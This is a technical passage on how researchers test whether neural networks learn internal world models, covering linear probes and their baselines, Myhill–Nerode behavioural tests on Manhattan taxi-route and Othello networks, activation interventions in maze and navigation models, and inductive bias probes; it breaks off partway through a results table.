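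### An oscillator in numbers

A weight bouncing on a spring shows how much the choice of variable matters. Without friction, its position is

x(t) = A sin(ωt + φ)

where A is the size of the swing, ω the frequency in radians per second and φ the starting phase. Suppose a network reads the position every Δ seconds and predicts the next one, and that each training sequence has its own A, ω and φ. The state then consists of the position, the velocity and the frequency, because all three affect what comes next.

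With A = 1, ω = 2, φ = 0 and Δ = 0.1, the positions at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 seconds are 0.71736, 0.84147 and 0.93204. The true velocity at 0.5 seconds is 2 cos(1) = 1.0806. Subtracting the first position from the third and dividing by 0.2 seconds gives 1.0734, an error of less than 1%. This estimate is a weighted sum of the positions, with weights of +5 and −5. In general, it equals the true velocity times sin(ωΔ)/(ωΔ), so the same two weights give an error of at most 1.5% for every frequency between 1 and 3. A similar sum over all three positions gives the velocity at the newest one, with an error of about 2% in this example.

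A linear probe on a window of raw positions would explain more than 99.9% of the variation in the velocity at the middle of the window, without using a network. A probe that reads velocity from a network's activations with 99% accuracy would do worse. Noise in the positions makes the estimate less accurate because dividing by a small time step magnifies it, but a longer window helps, and the estimate is still a linear function of the positions.

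For the frequency, we add the outer positions instead of subtracting them:

x(t+Δ) + x(t−Δ) = 2 cos(ωΔ) x(t)

The left side is 1.64940. Dividing it by twice the middle position, 1.68294, gives 0.9801, which is the cosine of 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by Δ gives the frequency, 2. Recovering the frequency this way requires dividing one position by another and taking an inverse cosine, and a weighted sum can do neither.

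A weighted sum of the positions doesn't help predict the frequency here. Shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of every position and leaves the frequency unchanged. If the data contain each sequence as often as its mirror image, any weighted sum that raises the estimate for one lowers it by the same amount for the other. The best linear probe on raw positions therefore predicts the average frequency every time.

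An oscillator's frequency is a non-linear function of the input positions, so a linear probe that finds it in the activations has found the result of a non-linear computation. Frequency can't be recovered from the single predicted position either, so it is a candidate for a world model that is both learned and emergent. It is also useful for the prediction, since the next position is 2 cos(ωΔ) x(t) − x(t−Δ), where ω is the frequency and Δ is the time step. However, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) concludes that trained transformers use another known method, the matrix exponential. The probe's results must still be compared with those from an untrained network, because random layers also compute non-linear functions, some of which may happen to vary with the frequency.

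### Geography in word counts

Counts of how often words occur together in text roughly reflect the distances between places, because the names of neighbouring places tend to occur near each other and near the same words. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compress these counts into a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each word.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why a linear probe works on such vectors. They found that how often two months or two years occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and they extend the idea to distances between places. They proved that, under this condition, the vectors vary as sine waves along their main axes. A slow wave that rises across the whole range approximates a coordinate, and a probe can improve the approximation by adding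 faster waves. The months kept their arrangement even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

The rough map is in the word pairs of the training text, not in the network's input. The prompt "Lyon", for example, contains neither a latitude nor any word-pair counts. The useful comparison is therefore between what the network learned and what those pairs would give by themselves.

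Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made that comparison for a well-known result. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes on the activations of the language model Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model had learned more than "superficial statistics". Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on the same data but replaced the activations with fixed word vectors. He also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector and so separates Paris in France from Paris in Texas. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains.

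| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Knowing only each place's country is enough to get a high R² here. Always guessing the average position of the country's places would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated only weakly with the true ones (0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe). When Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probe's training, every representation did worse on the missing continents than guessing the average position. This is evidence against a simple global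 axis that a probe could find on some continents and extend to others. It isn't conclusive, because a probe with thousands of inputs may have relied on country cues even if a better direction was available.

The baseline weakens the claim about Llama-2 but doesn't refute it. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, though the gap looks much smaller in R². The article vectors also had an unfair advantage, because each was already matched to the right place, while Llama-2 had to identify the place from its name. Barenholtz concludes only that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to distinguish a representation of the world from word associations.

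*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the same kind of baseline and found that smaller language models encoded little more geography than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study used only small models and a few hundred cities, so it was worth rerunning the comparison on their own data. Protein models need a similar check, because statistics over related protein sequences already indicate which parts of a molecule touch.

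### When the task asks for the state

Failures of the second condition are easier to spot. The last step in most networks is a linear map from the final activations to the output. If a network outputs some quantity, a linear probe for that quantity on those activations can copy the map.

Othello-GPT reads lists of Othello moves and learns to predict the next move. A second network could read the same lists and learn to predict what is on each of the board's 64 squares. If the second network is 99% accurate, a probe on its last layer will also be about 99% accurate, but this only repeats the network's test score. Intervening on the activations doesn't help either, because the probe and the output use the same numbers, so changing them until the probe reads "black" will also change the output to "black".

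The first network outputs probabilities for moves. These reveal some of the empty squares, since a legal move must go to an empty square, but not the disc colours, because many arrangements of discs allow the same moves. Disc colours therefore satisfy both conditions, as long as the network trains on moves. The board representations in *Chess-World-Model* aren't emergent, because its networks train on the board state.

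A board-trained network can still be worth studying, for example to learn at which layer the board appears or whether the network represents facts it wasn't trained to output, such as which discs have just flipped.

The condition for "emergent" excludes only outputs from which a simple map could read the state directly. The output can still depend on the state, as in Othello, where perfect prediction of legal moves depends on the discs' colours, so a network that manages it must get that information in some form. "Emergent" here doesn't mean surprising, and it doesn't refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.

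### Measuring how much comes for free

The most direct check is to run the same kind of probe on the raw input. This comparison can be unfair, though, because the input and the activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, and a linear probe can fit more when it has more dimensions to use. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained layers with a random map to a space of the same size as the activations. If the probe does as well there, the training added nothing the probe could detect. An untrained copy of the network is a convenient choice for the random map.

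Random networks retain a good deal of information about their input. In the first Othello-GPT study, by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, linear probes on the random network had an error rate of about 27%, compared with 47% for always answering "empty", so the probes were recovering some information about the moves. In Nanda and colleagues' study, the probe on the random network was right only 34% to 37% of the time. Always answering "empty" would do better, so beating this probe proves very little. Guessing each square's most common label is a more demanding baseline.

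Hewitt and Liang used a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the second layer of ELMo, a language model, and it scored 96.6%. The probe scored 96.3% on an untrained baseline, which put layers with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. Those vectors depend only on spelling. Judged by accuracy alone, training the upper layers seems to have added almost no information about parts of speech.

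Their control task, which gives each word a random tag, supports a different conclusion. The probe was 31.4 points more accurate on real tags than on random ones when it used the trained layer, and 20.6 points more accurate when it used the untrained one. They argue that the untrained layer makes it easy to identify each word, so the probe can memorise the word's usual tag. The trained layer makes this harder, so the probe must be getting its accuracy from something closer to grammar. Two equal scores can therefore have different causes, and an experimenter who ran only the untrained baseline would have dismissed the trained layer too soon.

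Where the property doesn't belong to single words, an experimenter can shuffle labels within groups instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning can be successfully transplanted. Transplants from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. Shuffling the true labels among states at the same step preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. In Othello, an experimenter could shuffle each square's labels among positions at the same move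 number to measure how much a probe gains from the move number alone.

Control tasks assume that a representation can't contain random labels, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests ranked it the most selective. A probe can only memorise a tag for each word if the activations reveal which word it is, so a high score on random tags also partly measures the representation.

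## Street maps and mazes, where a model must keep places apart

Probes need so many controls because they can succeed for reasons unrelated to a network's training. Another approach is to examine only the network's predictions, without using its activations. This can work in a domain with finitely many states because different states allow different futures, but those futures may differ only after several steps.

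### Sequences that separate two states

On the five-position line, positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next tokens, so no single token distinguishes them. The sequence "LL" distinguishes them because a walker can go left twice from 3 but only once from 2. "RRR" also distinguishes them, since it is legal from 2 and illegal from 3.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two states in a finite automaton without redundant states, some sequence is legal from one but not the other. If exactly the same sequences were legal from both, we could merge the two states without changing which sequences are legal overall.

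Vafa and colleagues built their tests on this theorem in a 2024 paper. They define the Myhill–Nerode interior of two states as the set of sequences that are legal from both. The Myhill–Nerode boundary is the set of sequences that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last token. For positions 3 and 2, the boundary includes "LL" and "L, stay, L". It doesn't include "LLR", because the first two tokens already separate the positions.

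A next-token test uses only sequences of length one. If two states have a large interior, a network can treat them as the same state and still pass. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

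Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs, so its height can be anything from 0 to 1,000. A program that ignores the board and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of one seventh would predict only legal moves unless a column was full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ of all states, or about 99.3%, so the program would score almost perfectly on a next-token test with no information about the board.

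### Compression and distinction

The scores compare the true boundary with the one implied by the network's predictions. Let q₁ and q₂ be two states, and let s₁ and s₂ be histories that lead to them. Write L(q) for the sequences that are legal from state q, and M(s) for the continuations that the network accepts after history s, with a threshold of 0.01 for each token's probability in the main tests. The true boundary B contains the shortest sequences in L(q₁) but not L(q₂), and the network's boundary B′ contains the shortest sequences in M(s₁) but not M(s₂). Then

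recall = share of B that lies in M(s₁) but not in M(s₂)

precision = share of B′ that lies in L(q₁) but not in L(q₂)

For two different states, recall is low when the network misses real differences between them, and precision is low when it makes distinctions that don't exist. Distinction recall and distinction precision average these scores over pairs of different states.

Compression precision uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "R, R, L" and "R, stay" on the line. The true boundary is then empty, so any difference in what the network accepts after each history is a mistake. The pair scores 0 if there is a difference and 1 otherwise.

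A network needs to do well on both kinds of pair. The program that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0.

The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can check them all. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one history, then checked the probability the model gave each of their tokens after the other history. The pair of histories failed if any token's probability fell below the threshold.

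### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main test, they matched the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 to a street map of Manhattan, a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, most of which an ordinary map would show as one-way segments. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, listed the turns as compass directions (N, NE, E and so on), and ended with a stop token. The network never received the map. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million combinations.

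They produced three kinds of training routes:

- Shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points, which gave 2.9 million sequences.
- Noisy shortest paths, for which they lengthened streets at random, as traffic might, and recomputed the routes. This gave 31 million sequences.
- Random walks, which took a random legal street at every intersection. This gave 91 million sequences.

A transformer with 89.3 million parameters did best on the shortest paths, and one with 1.5 billion did best on the other two. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the routes they generated were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

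| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

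All three trained networks do very well on the usual tests, though none is perfect, and the next-turn scores of 1.00 are rounded. Their compression scores are much worse. Even the random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states, although it separated different states almost without error. Its compression score was 100% when the test used continuations of only one token, so the failures appear only with longer continuations.

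The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, but the networks also do poorly at other thresholds. At 0.000001, the random-walk network's compression precision rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it accepted so many sequences that it could no longer distinguish most states. At 0.10, distinction recall was perfect, but compression precision fell to 0.16.

### The reconstructed maps

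Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the network generate a route for each. An algorithm followed the routes through Manhattan, adding real streets to the map wherever it could. When a route made a turn that didn't exist, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the endpoint that let the rest of the route continue legally for as long as possible. It could add only a few streets at each intersection, none longer than a set maximum.

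Many streets on the random-walk network's map crossed over others, and some ran in directions that contradicted their labels, such as a "northwest" street running east. The algorithm could add false streets up to half a mile long, with at most four streets per intersection, but it still couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

Even a network that had learned the map perfectly would produce some false streets if it occasionally made mistakes writing out routes. As a control, the researchers took routes from the true map and relabelled one randomly chosen turn in a fifth of them, matching the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map built from the network's routes. They concluded that the network's errors weren't just mistakes in writing out routes from a correct map.

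But the control covers only one kind of error. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the route still continues from the correct next intersection, so the algorithm can account for the error by adding a short false street with the wrong label. A network could also have a correct map but represent its current position wrongly. Its next moves would then fit some other intersection, perhaps a distant one, and the algorithm would have to add a long false street to reach it. A few such errors could produce a much messier map than the same number of relabelled turns.

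### Detours

In the other check, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one while it was giving directions. A random detour used any legal turn, and an adversarial detour used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The destination always remained reachable. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid at each detour rate.

| Training routes | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
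|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

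Replacing one turn in a hundred made about a third or more of the routes invalid for both networks trained on shortest paths. A driver with a street map could easily handle so few detours. The network trained on random walks handled detours well until at least half of its turns were replaced, which fits its better scores on compression and distinction.

### What random data add to the test

The same scores differ even more between the two Othello networks from the first Othello-GPT study. Here compression means treating two openings alike when they lead to the same board.

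| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the championship network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, only 5% of its games stayed valid, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. That second network is also the one whose internal board responds well to editing, so its behavioural and internal evidence agree.

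Part of the difference in scores between models trained on random data and those trained on purposeful data comes from what the scores count as correct. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal street that leads the wrong way. It would therefore reject most of the sequences in the true boundary and get a low distinction recall, even if it contained a flawless map. Similarly, a perfect predictor of championship Othello would rule out legal but foolish moves. With random walks or random games, every legal move has a fair chance of coming next, so predicting the data well means predicting what is legal. Random data therefore make the test fair to the network, whether or not they also help it learn the rules.

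Random data also help the network learn. They show it many different routes to each state and what can follow from there, including after strange moves that a good driver or player would never make, so a detour looks much like ordinary training data.

The effect of the amount of data is harder to separate from the effect of its variety. The random Othello set had about 140 times as many games as the championship set, and the random walks were the largest of the taxi sets. But the noisy shortest paths contained ten times as many sequences as the plain ones, and a much larger network was trained on them, yet the scores hardly changed. So volume alone doesn't seem to explain the taxi results.

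Training on random data doesn't guarantee perfection either. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tested chess networks on sequences chosen to expose mistakes, and every network predicted illegal moves, including those trained on random games. The choice of games and training method still made a big difference.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression precision on the shortest-path taxi data when a network learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. That makes sense because many states differ only after several tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict both the next token and its own next internal state. It also found that adding layers substantially improved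 performance on the taxi data, while widening them barely helped.

### Adding a passage to a maze

Behaviour can't show where in a network a failure comes from, so the next step is to edit the network's internals. Mazes suit this because a program can solve any edited maze. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on small mazes in a seven-by-seven grid. The input lists the passages between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, then gives the start and the target. The network has to write out the path cell by cell. The training mazes contained no loops, so each had only one solution.

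A probe that finds a maze's passages in the activations would prove little, because the input already lists them. Whether cells (1,2) and (1,3) connect depends only on whether that pair is in the list, so evidence of a world model has to come from interventions.

Spies and colleagues first noticed that some attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells of each passage to the semicolon that follows them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Unlike a probe, it can be trained without specifying in advance what to look for. They used decision trees to find which features went with which passage. In Terry, one of their two networks, each passage had a single feature. Stan, which encodes the order of the tokens differently, used a feature specific to the passage plus a general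 one shared by all semicolons.

To add a passage, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had recorded for it. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They then compared the network's path with the solution to the edited maze, over 200 examples for each passage. This test requires a complete route, which is more demanding than a list of legal next moves.

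Adding passages worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. Removal may also have worked less well because the removed passage is still in the prompt, where later layers could read it again.

Stan can't handle lists of passages longer than those it trained on, apparently because of how it encodes token order. Every attempt to remove a passage inside the network failed, because the mazes used for that test already had too many for Stan to handle. But switching on an extra passage in the same way produced the right path in 35% of cases, whereas Stan fails when the same passages are written out in the prompt. Someone who tested only its behaviour might have concluded that Stan couldn't represent the larger maze.

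### Transplanting a memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west, inside 3D replicas of real houses. The agent had to discover the layout for itself, unlike a maze solver that receives its maze in writing. It could sense only its own movement, so it had to infer walls from steps that didn't take it as far as they should have. Its only memory was the internal state of a recurrent network, which updates a fixed set of numbers at every step.

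In houses it hadn't seen in training, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always arriving by the shortest path. An agent that simply headed for the goal and followed any wall it met scored 46% on the same scale, even though an oracle told it which way to turn at each wall.

The researchers then copied the agent's final memory into a second agent, put that agent at the original starting point and gave it the same goal. They had trained this second agent in other houses to use such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0%, because it skipped many of the first agent's detours, and it sometimes crossed parts of the house that the first agent had never visited. The simulator has the floor plan, so it can calculate the shortest path for comparison.

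In two controls, the second agent received either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's route. Either way, it was about 13 points less efficient than with the first agent's memory. So that memory explains about 13 of the 22 points by which the second agent improved on the first, and the other nine must come from something else in the setup.

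The transplanted memory worked equally well for the trip back from the goal to the start, which is evidence against it being just a recording of moves to replay. A separate decoder could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The decoded plan's overlap with the true plan (the free space they share, divided by the free space in either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained network's memory. Some of that accuracy comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general, such as that corridors have two parallel walls.

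Replacing a whole memory is a cruder intervention than switching on one passage. It shows that the memory contains useful information about the layout, but nobody edited the memory to close a single doorway and checked whether the agent took another route. The test also depends on a second network that learned to read the memory.

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing sign of such maps in agents that also had a depth camera. They suspect that sight allows simpler strategies, so the agents don't learn a map. Similarly, when they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths, with 100% success in that house and 0% in new ones. A navigation task is a good test bed for internal maps only if the network can't do well without a map.

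### Edits that change the answer, and edits that change the state

Edits in other navigation experiments have had different results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used levels with a short route and a long one. Probes had found directions in the agent's activations that represent what it will do on each square. The researchers could make the agent take the long route by adding the "never" direction to squares on the short route and one representing a direction of travel to the start of the long route. The expected route is clear because they designed the levels, but the edit changes the agent's plan and not its representation of the level, so it is evidence of planning more than of a map.

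*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, in grid worlds. The researchers could decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. But when they replaced the activations at one layer with those from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's chosen action didn't change in any of 456 runs. Perhaps the model doesn't use the map, or perhaps changing one layer wasn't enough, since the Othello edits had to be repeated over several layers to last.

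A successful edit can also be ambiguous, because it may change the output directly without altering the state behind it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose a stricter criterion, under which an edit changes the state only if a later computation uses the new value as that state. In their own state-tracking task, they changed an internal value and the model applied the next operation to the changed value. They also examined a common way of steering language models, which adds an average difference in activations. In two settings, steering changed the output, but they found no evidence that a later computation used the new value as the state.

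For a street map, this criterion means putting the taxi somewhere else and then checking where its next move takes it.

### Inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk taxi network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. On new rides, the vector closest to the network's activation identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time at layer 18 of 48.

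The "teleportation" test used two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. For example, the destination might be north of X and east of T. The researchers gave the network a ride that ended at X, then subtracted X's vector from the activations at layer 11 and added T's. According to the street graph, the network should now go east. Across 200 such cases, the network made the correct move from T 93.0% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of cases when the edit used the vectors of random intersections.

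They used those 200 cases to choose the layer and the strength of the edit, so the figure may slightly overstate how well the edit works. Across all 24,877 suitable cases, the average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. The edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

A street test came closer to what Shih and colleagues ask for. The researchers inserted an intersection's vector, fed the network a legal move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection's vector grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence about the transition rule, which the Othello edits did not settle. In a separate test, linear probes correctly predicted 89.2% of the time where each legal move would lead, even from intersections they hadn't been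 trained on.

The network also seems to update its position at each step instead of adding up all the moves from the beginning. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information stored at earlier steps, the accuracy of a readout of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased the earlier moves instead, accuracy was 99.0%. Keeping only the last six positions gave 91.7% accuracy.

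To find its way to a destination, the network uses a representation of the goal's direction that is separate from its knowledge of the streets. Removing this representation left more than 99% of its moves legal but reduced its success rate for the most distant goals from 94% to 23%.

### Why a network with a good map gets lost

The network therefore has a fairly accurate internal map, even though its reconstructed map looked bad. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the network stores positions. Most of the variation among the 4,516 vectors fits into 244 dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap. On an ordinary ride, the correct intersection's vector is far stronger than the rest. When its signal weakens and noise builds up, another intersection's vector can dominate, and the network makes a move that would be legal at that intersection.

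Such mix-ups often do no harm, since intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. A next-token test misses them for the same reason. As with positions 2 and 3 on the line, confusing two intersections with the same exits becomes visible only some moves later, if the network hasn't recovered by then.

The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their goal by the shortest route, while the rides used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go account for 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of states on the map-drawing rides, but 57.4% of the rides that left the street graph. The detour test produces the same situation, because the least likely legal move nearly always leads away from the goal.

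The compression score depends heavily on the distance to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories and could read the same, correct intersection from the network at the end of both histories in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved only the destination, compression precision fell from 0.983 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away.

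For distant goals, a continuation typically has about 85 moves. The test checks 30 continuations for each pair of histories, or roughly 2,500 tokens, and the pair fails if any token is wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of one token in about 3,700 would be enough to fail half of the pairs. A low score on this test can therefore come from rare errors on long routes as easily as from a failure to recognise that two histories lead to the same place.

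If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. To test this, the researchers added the true intersection's vector at one layer after every move. The share of map-drawing rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691. Even with this correction, the network still failed more than a quarter of the detour rides. Adding one vector at one layer may be too weak a correction, or the weak position signal may not be the only cause of the failures.

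### What a behavioural failure can establish

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, had already argued that failures like these don't show that a world model is missing, because a network may have a good representation and fail to use it in a particular test. Anyone who claims that a network lacks a robust world model should therefore either examine its internals or give reasons to think that the test brings out everything the network can do.

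The random-walk taxi network is close to an ideal example. Its compression precision of 0.50 and its tangled map suggested that it had no coherent picture of Manhattan, but the interventions revealed one. The control with relabelled turns was in effect an attempt to give the kind of reason the workshop paper calls for, because it was meant to rule out the possibility that the network had a good map but faulty output. It didn't rule out the possibility that the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position on it.

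The two networks trained on shortest paths are a different matter. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same internal tests on them.

| Training routes | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Next intersection predicted by a probe | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.05 |
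| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 0.52 |

Here the internal representations look about as poor as the behaviour. The behavioural tests therefore correctly ranked the random-walk network far above the others, and their poor results for the others may also have been accurate. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found a similar divide in a different spatial task. A "foraging" network no longer needed its record of past directions from the eighth layer on, as though it had already worked out its position. In networks trained on shortest paths, dependence on that record faded much more gradually, with no clear point at which they had a finished map.

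Even so, internal tests have the same weakness that the workshop paper finds in behavioural ones. The linear probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest-path network identified the current intersection 91% of the time, while the simpler readout based on average activations was right only 19% of the time. The two teams used different methods and layers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the network encodes the position in a form that the averages don't capture. The teleportation test also uses these averages, so it could fail for the same reason. An experimenter who finds no map may have looked for it in the wrong form, as the first Othello team did with black and white discs.

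The two sides also disagree partly about what it means to recover a street map. By the behavioural definition, which is the one that matters to anyone who wants directions, a network whose routes sometimes pass through buildings hasn't recovered the map, whatever its activations contain. The results of Vafa and colleagues support this conclusion for all three networks, but at least for the random-walk network, they don't support the further claim that its internal map is incoherent.

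A better internal map doesn't always mean better driving, either. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a random-walk network with the same number of layers, each much narrower. It scored about the same as the large network on most of the internal tests and slightly worse on teleportation, yet it succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, against 63.1% for the large network. The difference was that it lost its place only about a third as often, by their count.

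## Orbits and oscillators, where several descriptions predict equally well

Any correct internal map of Manhattan has to connect the same intersections, so an experimenter knows what to look for. The laws of planetary motion are as exact as a street plan, but more than one world model fits them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths, and Isaac Newton later predicted the same positions from the force of gravity. A network that predicts orbits well might be using either method or a different one.

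A single step shows how close the two methods are. Choose units in which the star's pull has strength 1, and put a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. One step of 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.98007, −0.19867), and now it is at (1, 0). Newton's method needs only these two positions. It continues in a straight line and corrects for gravity:

r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − Δ² r(t)/|r(t)|³

This gives (0.97993, 0.19867). With Kepler's method, we use the earlier positions to work out that the orbit is a circle, then move the planet the same distance along it, to (0.98007, 0.19867). The answers differ by about 0.0001, whereas leaving out gravity would put the planet 0.04 away.

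MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains that Newton's laws, unlike Kepler's ellipses, apply to cannonballs and tides as well as orbits. That suggests testing a network on a new task.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so anything that learns from them has to favour some generalisations over others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a network with a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state. Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network on many small new tasks (training it a little further on each) and checks how it generalises.

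On the five-position line, each task gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. Positions 2 and 5 might get a 1, for example, and the others a 0. A copy of the network learns from 100 labelled histories, then predicts the label for histories it hasn't seen. The researchers ran 100 such tasks, starting from the same pretrained network each time, and calculated two scores:

- *Respecting state* is high if histories that lead to the same state get the same prediction.
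- *Distinguishing state* is high if, over many tasks, histories that lead to different states often get different predictions.

Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. As with compression and distinction, a network has to do well on both, because one that always predicted 1 would respect the state perfectly and one that made arbitrary predictions would be good at distinguishing states. But compression and distinction measure which moves a network accepts, while these scores measure how it learns a new task. They also depend only on whether two states are the same, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between labels such as "black" and "mine".

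Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and the two Mamba networks are newer designs that work in a similar way. Each table cell gives the score of an untrained network fine-tuned on the same tasks, followed by the score of the pretrained network.

| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
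|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
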